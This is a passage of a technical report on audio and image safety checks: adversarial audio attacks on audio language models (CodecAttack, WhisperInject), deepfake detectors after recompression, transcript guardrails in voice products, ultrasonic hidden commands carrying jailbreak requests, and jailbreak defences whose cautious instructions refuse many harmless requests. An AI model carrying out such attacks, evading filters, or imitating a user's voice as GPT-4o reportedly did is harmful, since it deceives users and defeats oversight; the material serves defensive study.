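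The attack also worked on codecs it was not trained on. In the banking scenario, Qwen2-Audio gave the attacker's answer in 74% to 90% of cases after MP3 compression at 64 kbps or more, but in at most 8% at 32 kbps or less. AAC stopped the attack more often. At 64 kbps or more, it reduced success in that scenario to 2% or less for two of the models, though Qwen2.5-Omni still gave the attacker's answer in 54% to 66% of cases. After AAC compression, attacks hidden in music succeeded much more often than those hidden in speech.

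Roh and colleagues attribute this difference to the bass in music, which they say raises the masking threshold and so protects whatever lies beneath it. That is hard to reconcile with how AAC works, because a higher threshold lets the encoder round more coarsely. The difference appears in their tests, but its cause is still unclear.

### Access, delivery and audible distortion

CodecAttack needs full access to the target model, and alterations made for one of the three tested models did not work on the other two. All three are open models, so attackers can get this access by downloading them. The tests give no evidence about closed models.

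The tests delivered the audio entirely digitally, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone involved. In the banking scenario the attacker phones the bank, but the tests included none of the narrowband codecs common on telephone lines, which remove frequencies above about 4 kHz. The tests therefore represent an uploaded file better than an ordinary phone call.

The attack also distorts the audio considerably. In the banking recordings, the alterations were only about 6 dB quieter than the speech. The speech stayed intelligible, scoring 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure, but its quality score was about 1.7 on a scale where a clean recording gets 4.6. Halving the permitted alteration raised the quality score to 2.6 but cut the attack's success rate on uncompressed banking recordings from 88% to 58% for Qwen2-Audio and from 82% to 30% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Roh and colleagues accept this trade-off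 because an alteration that barely affected quality would lie in the parts of the audio that codecs remove.

People may still understand speech that an attack has altered. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025), Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues tested this with their own attack, WhisperInject, which alters a harmless spoken question so that an audio language model responds with harmful text. The alteration can noticeably distort the sound, but five listeners who had not been told what to expect identified the spoken words in all 66 altered clips.

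WhisperInject did not prepare for compression, so it shows what ordinary processing does to an unprepared attack on current kinds of model.

| Processing | Phi-4-Multimodal | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 87.0% | 78.3% |
| MP3 at 128 kbps | 69.6% | 26.1% | 34.8% |
| MP3 at 32 kbps | 43.5% | 21.7% | 30.4% |
| AAC at 128 kbps | 56.5% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| Resampling to 8 kHz | 43.5% | 13.0% | 17.4% |

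Each figure is based on only 23 requests, so a single request changes it by more than four points, but the models still differ widely. MP3 at 128 kbps stopped most attacks on the two Qwen models but had no effect on attacks against Phi-4-Multimodal. AAC stopped fewer attacks than MP3 on the Qwen models, the reverse of what Roh and colleagues found for speech. Operators therefore cannot assume that a ranking of codecs for one attack or model will hold for another.

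### What a defender can expect from re-encoding

Re-encoding audio, like JPEG compression of images, often weakens an attack that wasn't designed to survive it, and sometimes stops it. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) reports that compression also interfered with a denial-of-service attack on speech models, but notes that it adds processing and may degrade speech. If a messaging service already compresses every voice note, attacks already have to survive one codec. Adding a different codec may disrupt alterations designed for the first, as AAC did for two models in the banking tests, but the operator has to test whether this works on its own model.

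Lower bitrates remove more of an attack, but also more of the speech. In the banking scenario, Opus at 16 kbps cut CodecAttack's success rate to between 2% and 36%, depending on the model. The figures from Andronic and colleagues and from Prescott and colleagues suggest that heavy compression can cause problems for customers, especially those with background noise. Resampling to 8 kHz looks useful against WhisperInject, but it keeps frequencies below 4 kHz, where CodecAttack has most of its energy.

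Compression helps against an attacker who has prepared for the codec mainly by forcing them to make their alterations louder. This matters when a person hears the recording and can object. A bank's voice agent has no human listener, and an automatic test for distortion would also flag customers calling from a busy street.

Comparing results before and after processing makes better use of the same computation, particularly when the processing uses a description of speech such as the Mel spectrogram. An audio language model may word its answer differently each time, so the comparison should cover the action it proposes, such as the amount and recipient of a transfer. Roh and colleagues expect their attack to get past WaveGuard, but they did not test it against WaveGuard's two strongest methods.

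These tests did not involve a real payment system. As with instructions hidden in images, a confirmation step limits the damage. If separate software verifies the PIN and asks the account holder to confirm the recipient, the model's output alone cannot release the money.

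## Detectors that lose accuracy after ordinary recompression

Many detectors of synthetic media look for faint traces left by programs that generate images or speech, such as slight regularities between neighbouring pixels. Ordinary compression can erase these traces as easily as it erases an attacker's alterations, and it may also add similar ones, so these detectors are prone to losing accuracy even when nobody is attacking them.

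### How compression moves the scores

A detector typically gives each file a score, and the operator flags every file above a threshold. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the scores of genuine files follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of fakes follow one with mean 4 and the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of genuine files by mistake. The share of fakes it catches is

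Φ(4 − 2.33) ≈ 95%,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. If compression lowers the fakes' mean to 3, the share falls to Φ(3 − 2.33) ≈ 75%. The operator now misses one fake in four instead of one in twenty.

Compression can also raise the scores of genuine files. If their mean rises to 1 and the fakes stay at 4, the old threshold still catches 95% of fakes, but false alarms go from 1% to 9%. Raising the threshold to 3.33 brings false alarms back to 1% but cuts detection to 75%. Moving the threshold fully restores accuracy only when both groups have shifted by the same amount, because it cannot widen a gap that compression has narrowed.

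Speech researchers usually report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common. In the illustration, it rises from 2.3% to 6.7% when the gap narrows from 4 to 3. Researchers find that threshold using the correct answers for the test files, so the equal error rate is a poor guide to the errors an operator would see with a threshold fixed in advance.

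### Synthetic images and video

*FaceForensics++* (2019), an early test set of manipulated face videos, compressed its videos at two strengths with H.264, a codec that social networks use. The percentages below are the share of single frames classified correctly.

| Who or what judged the frames | Uncompressed | Light compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with hand-designed features | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.4% |
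| XceptionNet, a deep network | 99.4% | 97.5% | 85.5% |
| 143 people, mostly students | 72% | 71% | 61% |

Light compression barely changed people's accuracy but lowered the hand-designed detector's by 27 points. The researchers trained a separate version of each detector for each quality level, so these losses come more from evidence that compression removed than from unfamiliar material. Unfamiliar compression weakens detectors further. When *Lips Don't Lie* (2020) tested XceptionNet on compression absent from its training, the chance that it scored a random fake above a random genuine video fell from 99.8% to 62.1%, where guessing gives 50%.

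A detector can also learn to rely on differences in file format between the real and generated images in its training data. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, examined GenImage, a large collection in which the real photographs are JPEG files and the generated pictures are uncompressed PNG files. Detectors trained on it began to classify generated pictures as real after JPEG compression, even at the high quality setting of 95. Because compression might have erased the generators' traces, the researchers also tested real photographs that had never been compressed, which contain no such traces. One detector recognised 80% of them as real in their original form, 95% after JPEG compression at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60, so it had partly learned to detect JPEG compression.

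The same flaw can make a detector look robust. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), one detector seemed to improve when its test images were heavily compressed. Half of that improvement disappeared when the researchers first re-encoded all the images, real and generated, in the same way.

In *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) uploaded 60,000 real and generated images to each of Facebook, X and Telegram, then downloaded them to measure how the platforms had changed them. X and Telegram used fixed JPEG quality settings of 87 and 85, while Facebook's ranged from 61 to 92. All three also shrank large images. They tested six detectors trained only on images that had not passed through a platform. The table shows the detectors' results on images from the generator FLUX.1 and on real portraits, before and after upload to Facebook.

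| Detector | Compressed copies in training | FLUX.1 fakes caught | Real portraits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | No | 86% → 3% | 100% → 100% |
| P2G | No | 93% → 82% | 99% → 100% |
| MISLNet | Yes | 86% → 93% | 99% → 41% |
| R50-E2P | Yes | 92% → 81% | 96% → 74% |
| R50-ND | Yes | 94% → 94% | 100% → 96% |
| CLIP-D | Yes | 98% → 91% | 95% → 79% |

NPR looks for relations between neighbouring pixels that generators create when they enlarge a picture. After Facebook's processing, it found hardly any of these relations and classified nearly every picture as real. P2G made the same error on faces from StyleGAN2, an older generator, and its detection rate fell from 93% to 2%. MISLNet caught more fakes than before, but only because it had started to flag most pictures, including real ones. An operator who checked only the detection rate would have wrongly concluded that Facebook's processing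 had improved MISLNet.

X leaves small pictures unchanged, and NPR detected 43% of the 512-pixel images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 both before and after they were uploaded there. Facebook recompresses pictures of that size without shrinking them. NPR's detection rate fell to 8% after upload to Facebook, so resizing cannot have caused the drop.

The problem persists with newer image generators. *TextRich* (2026) tests detectors on posters, screenshots and similar images from GPT-Image-2. In its tests, JPEG compression hurt the NPR detector's performance more than blurring or shrinking did.

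### Synthetic speech

Detectors of cloned voices also lose accuracy on telephone lines. For the 2021 ASVspoof competition, which tested such detectors, the organisers sent real and synthetic speech through working telephone systems. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) reports that the ten best systems did worse on narrowband lines, which drop high frequencies, than on wideband ones. The hardest conditions were GSM, an old mobile codec, and calls over the public telephone network.

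Entrants could prepare by compressing their own training data. *Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors* (2026) tests a newer detector on the same recordings without that preparation.

| Transmission | Bandwidth | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wide | 4.0% |
| G.722 | Wide | 5.7% |
| A-law | Narrow | 14.6% |
| Opus | Wide | 26.2% |
| Public telephone network | Narrow | 32.5% |
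| GSM | Narrow | 41.9% |

At 41.9%, the detector is close to guessing. Bandwidth alone does not explain the ranking, since Opus kept the high frequencies and still degraded detection more than A-law. The GSM figure varied by about ten points between training runs, so the order of the worst conditions is uncertain.

The 2021 competition also had a task with media codecs such as MP3, in which every system's equal error rate exceeded 15%. Most of the errors came from changes in the source of the genuine speech rather than from compression. With all the codecs pooled, the best system's rate was 0.55% when the genuine speech came from the collection used in training and 23.39% when it came from one of two new collections. The detectors rated speakers from the new collections as less genuine, perhaps partly because those recordings contained different amounts of silence. Compressing a file twice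 with different codecs reduced accuracy less than compressing it once with MP3.

*ASVspoof 5* (2024) describes a harder set of twelve conditions, including the neural codec EnCodec and MP3 followed by EnCodec. One entry, *ASASVIcomtech* (2024), had an equal error rate of 1.17% on uncompressed speech but lost much of its accuracy on MP3 followed by EnCodec and on a narrowband version of the codec Speex. Results on these conditions have since improved a lot. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports accuracy of at least 99.69% in all twelve, with MP3 followed by EnCodec still the weakest. In *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), error rates ranged from 2.88% to 4.48% across codecs and from 0.48% to 7.74% across voice generators, so error varied more with the generator than with the codec. But the list of codecs has been public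 since 2024, so developers can prepare for it, and a bank whose customers use a codec outside the list can't rely on these figures.

Neural codecs confuse deepfake detectors because many voice generators use the decoder of such a codec to produce their final sound. Developers have therefore passed real speech through neural codecs, labelled the result as fake and trained detectors on it. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) report in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* that one detector trained this way had an equal error rate of 1.01% on an uncompressed test set, but an average of 51.2% across seven neural codecs, which is no better than guessing. If a messaging app adopted such a codec to save data, a detector like this could flag real customers' voices as cloned.

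Very low bitrates may matter as much as the type of codec. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that neural codecs do far more damage than conventional ones, but their figures are less clear. On all three test sets, conventional codecs at 12 kilobits a second raised the error rate of XLS-R-SLS, a detector without that kind of training, about as much as neural codecs did.

### Training on compressed copies

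The usual remedy is to add compressed copies of both real and fake files to the training data, so that compression no longer helps the detector tell them apart. *UR Channel-Robust Synthetic Speech Detection System for ASVspoof 2021* (2021) did this with landline, mobile and internet-telephony codecs at various bitrates.

Random compression does not completely remove the bias that Grommelt and colleagues found, because the real photographs in GenImage were already JPEG files. Another round compresses them twice and the generated pictures only once, and a detector can learn that difference. The researchers instead selected real photographs saved at quality 96 and compressed the generated pictures once at the same setting. On test images at quality 95, average accuracy across generators rose from 53.9% to 67.2%. At quality 60, which is much stronger compression, it rose only from 50.6% to 55.1%,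 and guessing gives about 50%.

Abdullah and colleagues go further and train on pairs. For each recording, the network turns the original and a compressed copy into lists of numbers, z and z′. Training then minimises

L = L_verdict + 0.7 · |z − z′|, averaged over the recordings.

The first term penalises wrong verdicts on either version, and the second penalises any change the codec causes in the network's internal representation of the input. The detector had an average equal error rate of 12.77% under neural codecs, compared with 28.67% for existing detectors. However, the same seven codecs were used in training and testing, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work on codecs it wasn't trained on.

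There is little evidence on how detectors handle codecs absent from their training data, and it is mixed. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025), adding EnCodec copies to the training data barely lowered the equal error rate on ASVspoof 5, from 7.68% to 7.58%, although EnCodec was one of the test conditions. Adding noise, echoes and random filtering instead lowered it to 3.57%. Training on general distortion can therefore help with unseen codecs. But *ASASVIcomtech* also used random filtering and still failed on its two worst conditions.

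CLIP-D had trained on JPEG copies but never on a platform's output, and it lost at most 16 points in any category on the images from Facebook. MISLNet had also trained on JPEG copies, but it rejected most real portraits. Dell'Anna and colleagues attribute part of the difference to pretraining, since CLIP-D builds on a network already trained on a very large collection of images. Compressed copies are worth including in training, but an operator still has to test the detector on files from the actual platform or telephone line.

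### Recalibrating for each channel

An operator who knows how a recording arrived can set a separate threshold for each channel. This requires only genuine recordings, and a bank has far more of those than confirmed fakes. The operator sends genuine recordings through the channel, scores them and chooses the threshold that flags 1% of them. A few hundred recordings are not enough, because the threshold would then depend on the two or three highest scores.

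*Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) tested a correction of this kind on images. WebP compression, which many websites use instead of JPEG, raised the scores of real images by 0.90 or 1.10 standard deviations, depending on the network, and hardly affected those of generated ones. If the scores were normally distributed, this shift would raise a 1% false-alarm rate to about 8% or 11%. Subtracting an offset measured on real images brought their average score back to within 0.20 standard deviations of its original value. But it also lowered the scores of WebP-compressed fakes by 1.03 and 0.80 standard deviations, roughly the loss in the illustration above, so the correction removed some detections along with the false alarms.

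An offset applies only to the channel on which the operator measured it. A new codec needs a new measurement, and the old offset may even shift scores in the wrong direction. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that different neural codecs affect real and fake speech in different and very unequal ways. Files also rarely carry a full record of their conversions. Scores can shift for reasons other than the channel, as they did with the new speakers in the 2021 competition. For most of the image detectors in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024), the best threshold differed from one collection of real photographs to another.

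Even a strong detector can fail completely if nobody checks the threshold. The best entry in the open category of ASVspoof 5 had an equal error rate of 2.59%, but it accepted every fake at the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance. That threshold was about −0.64, while the entry's scores, which were higher for genuine speech, all lay between 0 and 1. The failure was not caused by a codec, and it did not show up in the equal error rate.

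### Matching known images

Platforms look for known illegal images, especially child sexual abuse material, by comparing each upload with a list of fingerprints. A cryptographic hash can't match a recompressed image, because changing one bit of a file changes the whole hash. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ, which describe roughly what a picture looks like. Perceptual hashing is also used to find extremist material and copyright infringements, according to *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown, 2022).

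In one common design, the software shrinks the picture to a small greyscale square and applies a cosine transform like JPEG's. It keeps only the coefficients for the coarsest patterns and builds a hash by writing a 1 for each coefficient above their median and a 0 for each one below. JPEG rounds coarse patterns the least, so recompression barely changes these coefficients, and a bit changes only if its coefficient was already close to the median. To compare two pictures, the software counts the bits that differ between their hashes and reports a match if the count is within a set limit.

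A higher limit tolerates more processing but produces more false matches. Suppose each bit of a 64-bit hash has an independent, even chance of differing between unrelated pictures. Two unrelated pictures would then match about once in 3.6 billion comparisons with a limit of 8 differing bits, and about once in 26,000 with a limit of 16. Against a list of a million known images, the lower limit would wrongly flag about one innocent photo in 3,600, and the higher one would flag practically all of them. Longer hashes, such as PDQ's 256 bits, can tolerate more differing bits at the same rate of false matches. The bits of real pictures are not independent, so a platform has to measure its false matches on real uploads.

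Perceptual hashes that tolerate compression are less tolerant of cropping and rotation, which move a picture's contents to other parts of the grid and can alter many coefficients at once. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) found that Apple's NeuralHash, which uses a neural network, also coped better with compression than with geometric changes. A platform can recover some missed matches by hashing each upload in several orientations, but this requires more comparisons and therefore produces more false matches.

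### Watermarks and provenance metadata

Developers can also mark synthetic media at the source, so that a check doesn't have to search for accidental traces. They may attach provenance metadata, a signed record of where a file came from, or hide a watermark in the pixels or sound. Social media platforms routinely strip the metadata on upload, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes. A watermark survives more processing and can help to recover the missing record, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). But *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that no watermark offers the best quality, capacity and durability at once. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) sets a reasonable minimum: a watermark should survive JPEG at quality 75, MP3 at 128 kilobits a second and moderate H.264 compression, all common defaults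 for shared files. Audio codecs can also shift a recording slightly in time, and a detector that relies on the original timing may then miss a watermark that is still there. A check should therefore not treat a missing mark as proof that a file is genuine.

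## Speech recognition and what a transcript leaves out

Detectors of cloned voices analyse the sound. Checks on what a speaker is asking for often use a transcript instead, because companies already had text filters when they added voice. How well this works depends partly on whether the model the filter protects receives the same transcript or the original sound.

### Two ways to build a voice assistant

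In a chained design, a recogniser turns speech into text, a text model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. In a direct design, an audio language model takes the sound as input and usually replies with sound. A separate recogniser can run alongside it to produce a transcript for filters, logs and the user's screen.

| | Chained design | Direct design |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter receives | The same transcript as the model | A transcript that the model does not use |
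| If the recogniser gets a word wrong | The filter and the model both receive the wrong word | Only the filter receives the wrong word |
| When the filter can run | Before the model starts | Sometimes only after the reply has started |
| Tone, speaker and background noise | Reach neither the filter nor the model | Reach only the model |

In the chained design, the filter and the model read the same transcript, so even when the recogniser mishears an amount, the filter checks the request that the model will act on. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends this design for support services and for work that needs many approvals, partly because the application can run its policy checks before the text model answers.

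The main attraction of the direct design is speed. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, replied to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. A check that has to finish before the reply starts can easily take longer than that.

### What voice products document

According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI ran its existing moderation model on transcripts of both the user's speech and GPT-4o's reply, and blocked the reply if the model found harmful language in either.

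In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o started to imitate the user's voice, which a transcript would not show. OpenAI therefore used a separate classifier to compare the output audio with the voice chosen for the conversation and stop the reply if they differed. In the company's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and 4% to 5% of its alarms were false.

OpenAI's documentation for its current voice products is less specific about what the checks receive. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), ChatGPT's newest voice models can listen and speak at the same time, and automatic checks examine inputs and outputs during the conversation. The checks can interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. The card does not specify whether they use sound, transcripts or both. Testers tried child-like voices and altered audio with these checks switched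 off, so their findings apply only to the models' own training. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) mentions "active classifiers" that can halt a developer's session, but it does not describe their input either.

OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* explains that the guardrails developers add to a voice agent check a transcript of its speech, by default every 100 characters. Text usually appears faster than the agent can speak it, so a guardrail can often cut off an unsafe sentence before the user hears it. OpenAI states in a related guide that its realtime agents support guardrails only on output.

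The user's words are harder to check in time because a separate recogniser transcribes them, and the transcript may arrive after the reply has started. A developer can turn off automatic replies and trigger each one only after a check, but the user then has to wait. OpenAI warns in its technical reference that the transcript may differ from the model's interpretation and is only a rough guide.

In OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), the recogniser wrote "I had otoo accident", while the voice model correctly understood that the caller had been in an auto accident. In *Gemini Live API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports saying "My wifi doesn't work". The transcript read "My wife isn't well", but the model responded to the wifi problem. A filter that looks for medical emergencies could react to "My wife isn't well". If the recogniser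 instead turned a worrying sentence into a harmless one, the log would show no sign of the error.

As a fix, OpenAI suggests asking the voice model itself for a transcript, in a second request that stays out of the conversation. In its examples, this cost 3 to 5 times as much as ordinary transcription when the request covered only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much when it included the whole conversation. The method removes errors that come from using two different models, but the model may still interpret an unclear word differently the second time, because it processes the sound again under different instructions.

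Output transcripts can also be wrong. In *Bug Report*, a user of gpt-realtime-2 on Microsoft's Azure describes a shopping assistant that was listing insurance plans in June 2026. The transcript stopped mid-sentence, but the voice went on to discuss cancelling a subscription and gave an invented expiry date. The user noticed such failures two or three times in about two weeks of testing. No guardrail reading the transcript could catch this kind of failure, though this is a single report.

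### How the choice of transcript affects a check

Speech recognisers are designed to produce the same words regardless of who is speaking or how they sound. A transcript therefore leaves out a sarcastic or frightened tone, the speaker's apparent age and identity, and sounds such as a scream or breaking glass. The words it includes are the recogniser's guesses and may be wrong.

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) tested how much those guesses affect a safety check. They took 100 harmless synthetic conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite one turn at a time to make it unsafe, in eight categories and at five levels of severity. A speech synthesiser then voiced the new turns, which gave 24,000 unsafe versions. Several models acted as judges and scored each conversation from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

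The main measure was

sensitivity = the smallest value of (s₀ − sᵢ) for i = 1 to 5,

where s₀ is the average score of the harmless conversations and sᵢ is the average at severity level i. A sensitivity of 0.3 means that even the level the judge noticed least lowered its average score by 0.3. A negative value means that the judge rated at least one unsafe level as safer than the harmless originals.

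| Judge and input | Exact script | Whisper Large transcript | Whisper Base transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, text only | 0.457 | 0.282 | 0.288 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text only | 0.080 | 0.015 | −0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, sound and text | 0.090 | 0.127 | 0.143 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, text only | −0.127 | 0.226 | 0.213 |

Whisper Large mistranscribed only 1.95% of the words in unsafe turns, and Whisper Base 5.27%. LLaMA lost over a third of its sensitivity with either model's transcripts. Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o did better with these transcripts than with the exact script.

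Ivry and Watanabe suggest that even rare transcription errors can erase the evidence in an unsafe turn because a few words carry most of it, but their figures make this doubtful as the main explanation for LLaMA's loss of sensitivity. If a turn has 20 words and errors occur independently, Whisper Large makes at least one error in about 33% of turns and Whisper Base in about 66%. LLaMA's sensitivity fell by 38% with Whisper Large and 37% with Whisper Base. Even if every error erased all the evidence in its turn, this would not fully account for the loss with Whisper Large, and sensitivity should have fallen further with Whisper Base because twice as many turns contain errors.

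Recognition errors also cannot explain why MiniCPM-o improved, since they add no evidence. The transcripts may have differed from the script in other ways, such as punctuation or the boundaries between turns. Ivry and Watanabe also chose the best prompt separately for each combination of judge and input, so the prompts may explain some of the differences. Whatever the cause, a recogniser's word error rate does not predict how well a safety check will work on its transcripts. An operator has to test the check on the transcripts it will receive, and again after changing the recogniser.

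Adding sound helped with some judgements. Ivry and Watanabe also measured how often the average scores put two severity levels in the right order. For hate, this share rose from about 54% with transcripts alone to 71% with sound and text, and for deception from about 61% to 76%. However, transcripts alone often gave higher sensitivity. In another test, the researchers scrambled the words but kept the rhythm and loudness of the speech. Delivery still had some effects on the scores, so the models do respond to how people speak, but these effects did not consistently improve their judgements.

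### A sound guard alongside a transcript guard

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks a recording's sound and its words separately, using two guard models that run in parallel. SoundGuard checks the recording for harmful noises such as gunfire, for a child's voice and for the voices of more than 6,000 public figures. ContentGuard transcribes the recording with Whisper and passes the text to a language model trained to recognise 15 kinds of unsafe content.

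Written rules combine the scores. For example, a service that generates speech might block a recording if

s(public figure) ≥ τ₁ and c(misinformation) ≥ τ₂,

where s is a score from SoundGuard, c is a score from ContentGuard, and τ₁ and τ₂ are thresholds. Neither score alone would justify blocking the recording, because public figures record ordinary interviews and a news report may quote a false claim. The operator can change a rule without retraining either guard model, and can see which score triggered it. The thresholds need care, though. Average accuracy on the researchers' own test set was 86.6% with every threshold at 0.5, but only 35.8% at 0.1 and 40.4% at 0.9.

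Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with general audio models that they had prompted to act as judges. On speech from their own test set, the results were as follows:

| What the system had to get right | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio | AudioGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the words were safe | 93.4% | 84.6% | 93.6% |
| The type or identity of the speaker | 35.7% | 28.9% | 83.2% |

AudioGuard hardly did better than Gemini 3 at judging the words, so its large overall lead on these recordings came from identifying speakers. That comparison favours AudioGuard because SoundGuard had learned a fixed list of public figures, while the general models had to name the speaker without such training. They may also have declined to answer. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, and it refused in 98% of the cases where it should have. If GPT-Audio follows the same rule, its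 low score is partly due to this privacy policy.

The published figures also contradict each other. Kang and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it is right about both the sound and the words, so combined accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on sound alone. But on recordings made with the voice generator ElevenLabs, they report 89.0% for the combination and 79.0% for sound. Their case for separate guard models is reasonable, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

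The most useful result for operators who already have a transcript filter is that a text guard model became more accurate when trained on the kinds of mistakes speech recognisers make. Kang and colleagues turned their training texts into synthetic speech and transcribed it again, which raised the model's average accuracy from 91.7% to 94.8% and removed more than a third of its errors. The test recordings also contained synthetic speech, which probably resembles the training material more closely than a customer calling from a street does. When the researchers added background noise to the speech recordings, AudioGuard's combined accuracy fell from 83.2% to 79.3%.

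AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per recording, compared with 3.2 for Gemini 3 and 2.5 for GPT-Audio. It ran on a local graphics processor, while the times for the other two include sending data over the internet. AudioGuard's time is still more than four times GPT-4o's average response time, so a service that waits for the verdict before replying loses much of the speed of a direct design.

### Commands that people do not notice

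Attackers can also exploit differences between what a machine receives and what people nearby hear. In 2016, a group that included Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner distorted spoken commands so that phones still recognised them but listeners could not make out the words. DolphinAttack (2017) used ultrasound, which people cannot hear. Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack on DeepSpeech left the original speech audible and changed only the transcript.

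If the recogniser understands a distorted or ultrasonic command, the command appears in the transcript in plain words. A transcript filter can then check it like any other request, even if people in the room couldn't understand or hear it. But some attacks, such as CodecAttack, target an audio language model that processes the audio directly. A separate recogniser may then transcribe only the harmless speech, leaving the filter with nothing to detect.

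Ultrasound commands work because microphones are slightly imperfect. The electrical signal from an ideal microphone would be proportional to the sound. As Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, explain, the diaphragm and amplifier of a real one add a small squared term and even smaller higher ones:

output = k₁S + k₂S² + …

Let m(t) be a speech signal and f a frequency too high to hear. An attacker can vary the strength of a tone at f in step with the speech, which is also how AM radio works:

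S(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft).

This sound contains only frequencies close to f, so people hear nothing. Squaring it gives

S² = ½ + m(t) + ½m(t)² + ½(1 + m(t))² · cos(4πft).

The first term is a constant, which makes no sound. The second, m(t), is the original speech at its normal, audible frequencies, and the third adds some distortion. The last lies around twice the frequency f, and the microphone's filter removes it along with the original tone, leaving a recording of speech that nobody in the room heard.

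A filter before sampling prevents aliasing, but it can't remove the spoken command. The squared term in the microphone's response has already produced the command at speech frequencies, which the filter has to let through.

DolphinAttack and similar methods usually required special ultrasonic equipment, but Ling and colleagues used an ordinary loudspeaker. They recorded its inaudible output on an iPhone 14 Pro one metre away in a quiet room. The hidden speech contained harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. A language model scored the answers from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. The highest scores were 0.94 for GLM-4-Air and 0.78 for both Grok-4 and DeepSeek. Two audio language models, GLM-4-Voice and Qwen-Omni-Turbo, scored 0.98 and 0.58 respectively.

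Moving the loudspeaker four metres away lowered Grok-4's score only from 0.78 to 0.76. The score was 0.78 with a separate Hikvision microphone and 0.68 with a Redmi Note 12 phone. In a listening test, 32 people tried to distinguish background noise containing a hidden command from the same noise without one. They were right 47.5% to 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

These scores combine success at delivering speech unnoticed with success at persuading a model to comply. For Grok-4, DeepSeek and GLM-4-Air, the researchers transcribed the recordings with Alibaba's speech recogniser and gave the models the text, so the test did not cover those companies' own voice apps.

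The recogniser did accidentally block one kind of text attack, which adds strings of meaningless characters that a synthesiser cannot pronounce clearly. The word error rate for these prompts was often above 75%, and they seldom worked on most of the models.

Hidden commands are difficult to detect with software. One proposed method looks for leftover high frequencies whose strength rises and falls with the speech. The Redmi phone kept those frequencies, but the iPhone and the Hikvision microphone filtered them out before any software received the recording. Asking the user to confirm the transcript would protect a bank transfer, but it would not help someone who has left a smart speaker unattended.

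### The cost of refusing more

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares two defences on ten open models. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model answer a request it should refuse. The researchers converted 100 harmful and 100 harmless written requests into speech and tested the harmful ones both unaltered and with five kinds of attack. One defence was VoiceShield, a guard model built on Whisper, and the other was an instruction telling the audio model to be careful.

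| Defence | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 16.5% | 30.7% |
| Cautious instruction | 6.4% | 46.1% |

The instruction prevented more harmful answers than VoiceShield, but both caused a similar number of extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented: about 1.7 with VoiceShield and 1.6 with the instruction. Compared with no defence, the models using VoiceShield gave 8 fewer harmful answers per 100 requests and refused about 14 more harmless requests per 100. With the instruction, they gave 18 fewer and refused 29 more. The models refused 17% of the harmless requests even without a defence, which suggests that many of these requests sounded suspicious. Everyday users would probably get fewer refusals.

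The averages combine very different results for different attacks. VoiceShield cut the success rate of openly worded attacks from 17.6% to 0.4%. It barely helped against an attack that repeated the same request in different voices, accents and languages until one version worked, lowering the success rate only from 45.8% to 44.1%. The cautious instruction lowered the success rate of that attack to 9.8%.

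Transcription might help here by discarding information about the voice, because a change of voice does not affect a text filter if the transcript stays the same. The filter could still fail when a strong accent causes recognition errors or when the attacker switches to a language the filter handles badly. Feng and colleagues did not test a transcript filter, so this possible advantage remains unmeasured.

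Delay was a smaller problem than refusals. VoiceShield's check took 0.14 seconds, and it saved time on blocked requests because the audio model did not have to answer them. The cautious instruction also seemed to make answers faster, but that average covers only the two requests that all ten models still answered.

The attack with many voices took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 3 seconds for asking once. An operator can make it less practical by limiting how often one account may repeat a refused request. To enforce the limit, the operator has to recognise the same request in a different voice, and comparing transcripts is a simple way to do that if the language stays the same.

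## Text inside images: OCR filters and models that read pixels

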